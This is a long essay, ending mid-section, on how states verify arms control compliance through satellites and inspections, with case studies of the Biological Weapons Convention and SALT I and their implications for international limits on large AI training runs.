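# Satellite Monitoring and On-Site Inspection: Compliance Records in Arms Control and the Prospects for AI Agreements

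## How states check compliance: satellites, inspectors and the steps between

Arms control limits weapons by agreement between the states that hold them or could build them. A government that accepts a limit wants to know whether the other parties comply, and it can check by methods ranging from satellites to inspectors inside factories. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. The talks had produced five signed agreements by the time the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Washington and Moscow signed three more by 2010. At first each side monitored the other only from outside, according to Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019). Data exchanges and visits by inspectors came later.

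The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed that states limit or declare the largest computations used to train AI models. The data centers that run these computations are large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so states could try to monitor such an agreement entirely from outside. The arms control record is directly relevant to whether states would then comply as they have with verified treaties or as they have with unverified ones.

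### National technical means

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own technical tools for monitoring another state from outside its territory, such as imaging satellites, signals interception, radar and seismometers. The phrase appears in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, on defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, on the missiles themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both in May 1972, and the pair is usually called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

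Photography was the main tool. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, part of the CORONA program, flew in August 1960. It took pictures on film and dropped the film back to Earth in a capsule, so several days could pass before anyone in Washington saw them. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified documents, CORONA covered very large areas and showed objects such as buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks. A second satellite, GAMBIT, photographed a small number of targets in enough detail for analysts to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. By 1968 analysts trusted this coverage enough to declare that the Soviet Union had opened no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any new complex.

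A picture of a missile reveals little about its performance. To learn more, the United States intercepted telemetry, the signals that a missile on a test flight sends to its own engineers. Ships, aircraft and ground stations around the Soviet border intercepted most of it, and a satellite named RHYOLITE began doing so in 1970. Other satellites picked up radar emissions, which revealed new radars and new ways of operating old ones. The Vela satellites detected the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space. Underground explosions have to be detected through their seismic waves, which scientists in the early 1960s could not always distinguish from those of an earthquake.

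Civilian satellites have since caught up with much of this. The resolution of civilian images improved from 80 meters in 1972 to one meter in 1999 and about 30 centimeters by 2021, and by then fleets of small satellites were photographing the entire planet daily (Glaser and Niemeyer, *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, 2021). Radar satellites send out their own pulses and work through most cloud. Hyperspectral sensors, which split reflected light into hundreds of narrow bands, can identify surface materials, though some only at a resolution of 20 to 30 meters. All of these instruments work best on things that are in the open or give off a signal. This is why the SALT agreements counted launchers rather than warheads. Satellites could in principle detect a launcher, but counting warheads required inspections that Moscow refused, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification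 Issue* explains.

The term "national technical means" is vague because spy satellites were secret. Both countries had operated them for a decade, and neither discussed them in public. American officials treated even the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance as classified, but Congress was unlikely to trust a treaty without knowing how the government would check it. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, suggested a separate, openly acknowledged satellite whose only job would be to verify treaties. The administration did not take up the idea, and the negotiators settled on a euphemism that let each government promise not to interfere with sensors that neither admitted to having. The wording carried some risk. In March 1972 an officer of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that ran the American satellites, speculated that without an agreed interpretation the Soviets might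 later challenge the satellites or the listening posts in third countries.

The NRO was also less sure of its satellites than the negotiators were. One of its officers wrote that the agency's main concern was to moderate the "patent optimism" about verification in the government's draft studies. The Space Review quotes another officer, Major General Lew Allen, who warned after the signing that an anti-missile interceptor disguised as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile would be very hard to identify in photographs, and that the Soviets could test it without sending any telemetry.

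### From a bare promise to inspection anywhere

Verification between states can be "extremely intrusive" or "entirely remote" (Panda and McKeon, *Trust, but P(verify)*, 2026). There are several steps between the two, and an agreement can also have no verification at all. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but still has no standing international system for checking that states comply.

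One step up, a treaty may have no provisions for checking compliance, and its parties rely on their own intelligence. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited battleships, worked this way. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that shipyards built these enormous vessels in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no verification provisions either. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), American officials thought their intelligence services could tell a harmless Soviet satellite from an armed one.

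The 1972 agreements protected monitoring by barring each side from interfering with the other's sensors or deliberately concealing things from them. A camouflage net over a missile site could then be a breach even if everything under it was permitted.

Data exchanges and notifications come next. Like displays of equipment and the bans on concealment, they are cooperative measures, which make monitoring easier. (Podvig and Woolf also apply the term to inspections, but the narrower sense used here helps to keep the steps distinct.) A declaration lets analysts compare satellite images with a list of declared locations and numbers instead of searching a continent for an unknown number of missiles. A missile anywhere off the list is evidence of a breach.

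On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility, under rights and procedures set by an agreement. It usually covers declared sites, which are those a state has reported. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants in this way under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. An American official justified such inspections in 1967 by saying that a government could often locate another country's nuclear facilities on its own but could rarely tell what went on inside them.

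Inspectors can also stay permanently at a factory gate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and each country kept a continuous monitoring system outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. Glaser and Niemeyer describe this as treating the plant as a "black box", because the monitors look only at what enters and leaves. At the Soviet plant, a sensor indicated whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This method provides no information about plants without monitors.

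Undeclared sites, the relevant facilities that a state has not reported, require a stronger measure, the challenge inspection. A party can request one at a place it suspects, whether or not the site has been declared. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed the most demanding version, "anytime anywhere" access to missile-related facilities. The Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter American plants.

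### Data, findings and judgments

Verification involves three separate steps, though governments often speak of it as one activity. Monitoring is collecting data. Verification proper is deciding what the data show about the items that a treaty limits. A compliance judgment is deciding whether the other party has met its obligation. For example, a satellite may photograph a row of new pits, and analysts may conclude that they are missile silos and that the total now exceeds the limit. Ministers must still decide whether to call it a violation and how to respond.

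No outside body judged compliance with the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties. Each state analyzed its own data and decided for itself whether the other was complying. The parties took their complaints to a confidential joint body, such as the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which they set up for the 1972 agreements. Podvig and Woolf stress that decisions about compliance nearly always depend on judgment, and sometimes on politics.

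They illustrate this with the Russian RS-24 missile. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, did not allow a party to add warheads to an existing type of missile, or to evade that rule by renaming the missile. In 2007 Russia flight-tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The two missiles were essentially identical. The change allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed, so there was a good case for calling it a militarily important violation. By all indications both governments understood this. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell it from the Topol-M.

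Governments also make such judgments before there is a treaty. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy outlet, no seismologist had produced either number. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate.

### How much detection is enough

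Because no arrangement can detect every violation, the United States and the Soviet Union designed their treaties with the aim of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A violation counts as significant if it would change the other side's military position, and detection is timely if that side can still make up for the change, for example by building weapons of its own.

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in early 1988. He claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States seeing some sign of it. He conceded that some missiles might stay hidden in the expanses of the Soviet Union, but said that a secret force large enough to matter would be possible "only at great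 cost and risk", as Belcher (1988) reported for the Washington Times in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, similarly told the committee that the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but not an effective military force (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* also argues that the ability to detect and respond to cheating deters it.

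A violation below the threshold still matters politically, and both superpowers would have demanded an explanation for one. The threshold also changed. American officials in the 1970s asked for "adequate" verification, which the Reagan administration replaced with "effective" verification, meaning a stronger emphasis on inspectors.

Not everyone accepted that inspectors would add confidence. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from the time of the INF debate, argued that if Washington sent inspectors to a suspected site and they found nothing, it might feel reassured or might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. The commentary treated the absence of any motive to cheat as the real safeguard. Its warning about suspicious governments is fair, but it applies less to a monitor who sits at a gate all year than to a team that arrives after an accusation.

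### What access gives away

States seldom admit inspectors, even though inspectors can settle doubts about compliance. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that reassures one side about banned weapons can also reveal the other side's weaknesses.

They set this out as a game. State B could arm, and state A watches. In each period B may spend an amount k on arming, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ, at which point everyone knows. If the attempt fails, A still learns of it with probability τ. A deal under which B lets nobody in can hold only if

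δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value that the deal saves the two sides by sparing them an arms race or a war, G is how much better off B would be newly armed than under punishment for cheating, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat. A can withdraw the rewards of the deal only if it learns of the arming, either because the arming succeeds or because A's sensors detect the attempt. With illustrative values of δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, G = 12 and S = 2, A must catch about half of the failed attempts. If the deal saves twice as much (S = 4), one in five is enough. Remote monitoring with the same sensors may therefore be enough for one agreement but not for another.

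If transparency (τ) is too low for A to verify compliance, B can raise it by granting more access. But inspectors may also learn things that improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. If the shift is large, A may do better by abandoning the deal and using what it has learned, and B will foresee this and refuse. No deal is possible if every level of access that reveals enough for A is unsafe for B.

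Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime rather than to hide weapons, and that Washington misread the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly to keep France from learning that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

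The INF Treaty became possible once the United States stopped demanding the right to inspect anywhere and asked instead for intrusive inspections with access to only one production facility. Both sides understood that the Soviets could hide some violations under these rules. They accepted this because the rules still met the standard Nitze described and exposed much less than unrestricted inspections would have.

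### Telling weapons apart from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why the trade-off is severe for some weapons and mild for others by looking at two features of the technology, since nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. It depends on size and shape, whether the two versions are developed separately, how armed forces deploy the item, and how fast an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft, while one in a drone factory may learn about many other military and commercial drones.

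A deal requires more monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), and states risk more by allowing that monitoring when the technology is widely used across their military and civilian economy (high integration). Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 military technologies on both variables. Because some technologies changed category over time, there are 29 cases.

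| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements, some with remote monitoring only | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, eight of them without cooperative monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspection | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953. Almost no agreements; the Biological Weapons Convention is the exception |

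Anti-satellite weapons belong in the last cell. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it, and in the talks of 1978 and 1979 the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would disclose too much about American satellites. The NRO had a similar problem in 1969 with a proposed ban on testing missiles that release several warheads, because its own satellites released several film capsules. It tried and failed to write a definition, based on weight, drag, and time and place of release, that would cover the warheads but not the capsules.

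The two studies share an author but explain one important episode differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964 but reached one in 1972 with SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and for war, but by the end of the decade the military missiles stood in hardened silos that looked like nothing in the space program. Both changes happened within the same few years, so the episode cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters because, on the first account, better sensors widen the range of things that states can limit without inspectors, while on the second they achieve little as long as the forbidden activity looks like a permitted one.

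The table calls for caution because Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, as either high or low, and two of the four cells hold only a handful of cases. The data set also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not show where AI computing belongs. The article in War on the Rocks places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology fermenters.

### Comparing the records

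Comparing violation counts for treaties with and without inspectors would be misleading, because states have relied on remote monitoring mostly where the limited item was easy to see and recognize, and have insisted on inspectors where it was not. If remotely monitored treaties turn out to have a good record, the reason may be that battleships and missile silos are hard to hide. A good record for silos does not show that remote monitoring would work as well for something that looks ordinary from above.

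Other differences between treaties also complicate the comparison. A treaty that nobody can check may appear to be honored for decades because nobody can see the breaches. States also differ in how much reason they have to cheat. Podvig and Woolf note that several US-Soviet agreements codified forces that the parties would probably have chosen anyway, which left little reason to cheat. Domestic politics also affects how much monitoring states write into a treaty, which is the subject of a 2026 book by Vaynman, summarized in the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Some of these problems shrink when a treaty loses its inspectors but the banned weapons stay the same. The INF Treaty is especially informative for this reason, because its inspections ended in May 2001 while it still banned the same weapons.

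Five questions, put to every agreement, keep such differences in view:

1. What did the agreement limit, and was it visible from outside?
2. Which violations are established, in the sense that the violator later admitted them, or that access or documents confirmed them?
3. How long was the detection lag, the time between the start of the prohibited activity and the first charge by another party?
4. Did the dispute end in a return to compliance?
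5. What became of the agreement?

This section applies these questions to agreements ranging from the unverified ban on biological weapons to nuclear safeguards with inspectors on the ground. They were chosen for their range and the quality of their documentation, not at random, so the share of them that a state violated does not show how often states cheat in general. The documentation is also lopsided, since much of it comes from American archives and accusations. Podvig and Woolf, who call their cases illustrative, leave out the disputes that Moscow raised.

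## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban with no verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect on March 26, 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were its depositaries, the governments with special responsibility for the treaty. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history while the convention was in force.

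### What the convention bans and what it leaves out

The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up any weapon or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Whether most biological work is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it breaks the convention if it grows the same bacteria to fill a bomb.

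The convention has no inspectorate, and it does not require states to declare their laboratories or production plants. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, holds a veto. In 1991 the parties agreed to report any past work on biological weapons or on defenses against them, but this commitment is political, not legally binding, and covers only work since 1946.

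### The Soviet program

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. From about 1972, a second program used the new field of genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West, helped push for this work. They presented genetic engineering as a military need so that the field would become established at home.

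Zilinskas dates the decision to start the program to between 1969 and 1971, before any country had signed the convention. The lack of inspectors therefore cannot have prompted that decision, though it must have made the program easier to continue after 1975. The United States was not subject to inspection either, and it had already given up its weapons.

Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, which the Soviet government created in 1973 as a civilian cover. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir of his years as its first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The Defense Ministry ran its own laboratories, about which much less is known. All the official documents from the time remain classified, and nearly everything public about the program comes from former Biopreparat employees, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

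### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) died of anthrax. At Compound 19, a military facility in the city, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines had run for several hours. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*).

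American satellites had photographed the city that spring, but analysts went back to the pictures, and to intercepted signals, only after reports of a disaster with as many as a thousand dead had reached the West. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, they then found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation.

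The images were consistent with an accident at a weapons plant, but they could not rule out the Soviet account, since a government fighting anthrax from bad meat might also close roads and disinfect buildings. The dispute was still going nine years later. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum to the deputy director of the CIA, Einsel (1988) noted a public meeting on the incident at the National Academy of Sciences and two more planned at universities that week.

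Evidence from the ground settled the matter. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a study in *Science*, mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone ran parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would be very unlikely to produce. International experts also examined autopsy samples that local pathologists had saved, and these contradicted the claim that the victims had eaten the bacteria.

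### The defectors and the visits

By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had collected a good deal of information suggesting a Soviet offensive program. Their governments did not act on it until late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described an effort ten times larger than either country had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher took the information directly to Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited the two countries to send a joint team.

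The fullest public account of what followed is by David Kelly (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits, so his account is first-hand, but it gives only one side. The three governments spent months negotiating the conditions of access, and the Soviets used the time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes. At Obolensk, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine. At Koltsova, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

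The Soviets also insisted on return visits, and in December 1991 their inspectors toured four American sites. They found old storage bunkers and derelict weapon-filling lines from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a production capability in reserve. Kelly saw this as an obvious attempt to match the charges against Moscow.

In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention by running an offensive program, and he ordered the program to stop. A second senior defector, Biopreparat's former deputy chief Ken Alibek, reached the United States the same year. He had taken part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the inspectors.

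That September the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three, they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapons-filling lines. But the agreement allowed only four sites per round, and the Russians defined a site by its legal boundary, so when a suspicious plant shared its grounds with another organization, inspectors had to give up a visit elsewhere to see the neighboring buildings.

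The agreement did not cover military laboratories, and Russia never opened them. In October 1994 Russia gave an account of its past program that the other two governments found inadequate, but they came to see other business with Moscow as more urgent. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington did not answer.

Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's information without producing a "smoking gun". The visits gave the inspectors evidence that no satellite could have collected, but the teams relied heavily on the defectors. They chose the first four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well, and without him they would have had much more trouble deciding where to go and which explanations to disbelieve.

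### Why satellite images were not enough

Satellite images helped the teams plan their visits but were much less useful for determining what a plant was for. The convention's member governments later examined the reasons in detail. In September 1991 they set up VEREX, a group of experts, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) rates the chance that a satellite would detect a violation as low. Commercial satellites of the time could show security fences, roads and some waste treatment tanks, and some sensors could give a general idea of a building's heating and cooling. But the experts knew of no distinctive outward sign of microbiological work. Nearly all the equipment also has civilian uses, so a vaccine factory may have the same fences, tanks and cooling as a weapons plant. A fermenter,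 War on the Rocks notes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Ground sensors near a site would also have difficulty detecting a violation, since little biological material was likely to escape. The experts made a partial exception for open-air test ranges, where aerial images might distinguish permitted from prohibited activity.

Satellite cameras have become far sharper since 1993, but the problem remains. Images taken since 2022 show ten new buildings at Sergiyev Posad-6, a restricted military site near Moscow where Soviet scientists worked on turning smallpox and Ebola into weapons, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*. Specialists have inferred from the design that the buildings are for biological work. An army studying defenses against dangerous viruses would also need secure laboratories, so the images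 don't show whether Russia is complying with the convention.

### The attempts to add verification

VEREX examined 21 measures in four sessions, ranging from surveys of scientific journals to inspectors stationed permanently at a plant. The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish prohibited from permitted work, but that some would strengthen the convention, especially in combination. They suggested mandatory declarations more often than any other measure for use in combination. Such declarations could also help analysts interpret satellite images.

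Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman had a 210-page draft, which would have created an international organization to visit declared facilities and investigate suspicious ones. In July the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it, and the talks collapsed. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that few governments had expected Washington to reject the negotiations as well as the text.

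The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would endanger American security and business interests. Drug companies feared for their trade secrets. The Russian visits had already alarmed them. In 1994 Pfizer let Russian inspectors into two of its sites only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally, and Kelly considers the industry's reaction one cause of the American decision. Critics such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson answered that the United States was undermining the effort against biological weapons while warning the world about Iraq's. Many American allies regarded the draft, which already contained concessions to Washington, as the best text they could get.

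The worry about trade secrets looks exaggerated. Britain held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and the Netherlands and Canada jointly held another at a large vaccine plant. All three governments told the VEREX experts that the inspections had not compromised commercial secrets. Evans Medical, a British company, also received the Russian inspectors in 1994 without much trouble.

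The doubt about compliance is harder to dismiss. In Russia, teams with good intelligence and the backing of two governments could not establish whether the program had ended, and Kelly himself doubted that any procedure yet devised could. But a protocol could still have been useful without settling the hardest case. Mandatory declarations would have required the Soviet Union to account for dozens of institutes or leave them off a list that other governments could check against their satellite images.

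The parties did not return to verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, whose mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States*, 2025). A session in February 2026 made modest progress.

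By the end of the next session, on August 21, 2026, delegates had agreed on most of the draft, including nearly all of the passage on compliance and verification. That passage only lists what future discussions of verification might cover, so adopting it would not create any inspections. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session before its mandate expires is on December 7–11, 2026.

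### The five questions

The Biological Weapons Convention limited agents, toxins and equipment according to their purpose. Satellite images could show the buildings, but not the purpose of what was inside.

Yeltsin's admission and the visiting teams' findings establish that the Soviet Union violated the convention with a weapons program that ran from 1975 to at least 1991. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to claiming that the program was purely defensive. The allegation that Russia has an offensive program today has not been established.

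The detection lag was about five years, from when the convention took effect to the American questions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. Those questions concerned a single accident, which came to light because people died. It took another ten years before the United States and Britain could confront the Soviet Union with a credible account of the program's size.

Nobody outside Russia can say whether the dispute ended in a return to compliance. Some Biopreparat facilities closed or changed their work, though partly because Russia had run out of money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the program continued at least into the 1990s, and its most important sites were still closed to outsiders in 2012.

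The convention is still in force. The other parties did not withdraw when the violation became public, and more than fifty years after the signing they still have not agreed on how to verify compliance.

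## SALT I: counting missile launchers by satellite

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, the half of SALT I that limited offensive missiles. Its limits applied to objects that satellites could count, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which had opened for signature about six weeks earlier and banned work that satellites could not recognize.

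### The ceilings

The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by barring both sides from starting to build additional fixed launchers on land after July 1, 1972. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,618 of them and the United States with 1,054, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). A separate ceiling allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. The Soviets had to dismantle an older launcher, on land or at sea, for every submarine launcher beyond the 740th.

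The agreement had a five-year term, during which the two governments hoped to negotiate a permanent treaty. It expired in October 1977 without a replacement, and both governments said they would keep observing it. They signed its successor, SALT II, in June 1979. The U.S. Senate never approved SALT II, but each government said it would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did.

### Fitting the limits to the satellites

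American planners first wanted to limit the missiles themselves. Around 1966 they turned to launchers, which satellites could monitor more easily, as Sidney Graybeal explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal had helped negotiate SALT I and then represented the United States on the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the joint body for compliance questions. A silo is a deep shaft in the ground and cannot be moved. A submarine has a fixed number of launch tubes, which counted toward the limits once the submarine left port for sea trials.

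The Interim Agreement limited launchers but did not cover missiles in storage, so either country could own more missiles than it had silos. SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, later tried to narrow this gap by barring both sides from storing more ICBMs at launch sites than they normally needed. The Interim Agreement also set no limit on warheads per missile, although the United States was already deploying missiles that carried several. Over the following years both countries added thousands of warheads without adding to their permitted launchers.

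The freeze also did not cover mobile launchers, which a satellite may miss because they move. The United States could only declare that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. At the 1979 hearing, Senator John Glenn asked about a press report that the Soviets had deployed 40 mobile SS-16 missiles, but officials deleted the CIA's answer from the published transcript.

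Article V banned interference with the satellites and deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The concealment ban did not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that already covered its work could continue to do so.

No violation of the rule against interference was established. In 1975, articles in the American press accused the Soviets of blinding satellites with lasers. Intelligence analysts traced the apparent blinding to large fires along broken natural gas pipelines in the Soviet Union, and the United States never raised the matter in the SCC.

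### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in December 1972, and it held its first session in May 1973. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commission could not rule against either side, so a complaint ended only when the side that had raised it was satisfied or gave up.

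Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy kept the exchanges candid. The delegates could even use the word "cheating" with each other, but the Soviets reacted badly to hearing it in public. The Soviets objected when the United States published a summary of the disputes in 1978.

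The commission spent most of its time on practical matters, above all the rules for dismantling old weapons. It spent a small share on complaints, and about half of that was on complaints against the United States. Buchheim said the Soviets more or less insisted on this balance and would find something to raise if their own activities received too much attention.

American intelligence agencies reported anything questionable to a group from several departments, and the president decided whether to raise it with the Soviets. The group had to consider what a complaint would reveal, because if the Soviets learned exactly what American sensors could detect, they would also learn what the sensors missed. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about this was one of the best deterrents to cheating, but he knew of no case in which secrecy had prevented the United States from raising a question.

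Glenn worried that, after spending months persuading the public to support a treaty, an administration might not want to announce that the other side was breaking it. Graybeal answered that supporters had the most reason to complain early, because an unresolved suspicion would destroy the treaty.

In February 1978 the State Department sent the committee a summary of the compliance questions to date. Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, had recently written in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets were cheating, and the Carter administration needed senators' votes for SALT II. A July 1979 update lists eight questions raised by the United States and six raised by the Soviet Union. Three of each country's questions concerned only the ABM Treaty.

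### The extra silos

In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviets were building about 150 silos of an unfamiliar design at their missile fields. Like missile silos, they were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and equipment for suspending something inside. If they were for missiles, they violated the freeze.

The Soviets replied that the silos were hardened control posts for launching the missiles in neighboring silos. Further intelligence supported this, and in early 1977 the United States closed the matter but continued to watch the sites. Even the Heritage Foundation, which distrusted the Soviet record, found it implausible that Moscow would install 150 illegal missiles, since the Soviets could not expect to hide a program of that size. Its concern was that they might convert the silos later with little warning.

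Satellites had found the construction without help from Moscow, but the outside of a silo did not show its purpose. This was a milder form of the problem at Sverdlovsk, and easier to resolve because a silo must eventually contain either a missile or a control room, and the two require different equipment and activity around them.

### The late dismantling

The clearest violation concerned old launchers that the Soviets had promised to dismantle. Under procedures that took effect in July 1974, dismantling had to begin when a submarine with replacement launchers left for sea trials and finish within four months. The procedures were meant to ensure that restoring an old launcher would take longer than building a new one.

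The Soviets had to dismantle 51 launchers by early 1976 and were late with 41. They admitted this in the SCC before the United States could complain. They promised to finish by June 1 and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises. At the hearing, however, the committee's chairman read out an article by the columnist Jack Anderson, who claimed that American intelligence had found that the work was not finished until October. The published testimony does not show which account is correct.

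Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the SCC's procedures, and the only violation he knew of. Raymond McCrory, a CIA official, said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more operational launchers than the agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement itself. McCrory left that question to the lawyers, but Graybeal confirmed that the procedures were legally binding. The delay therefore counts as an established violation, though it concerned a deadline and gave the Soviets little if any military advantage.

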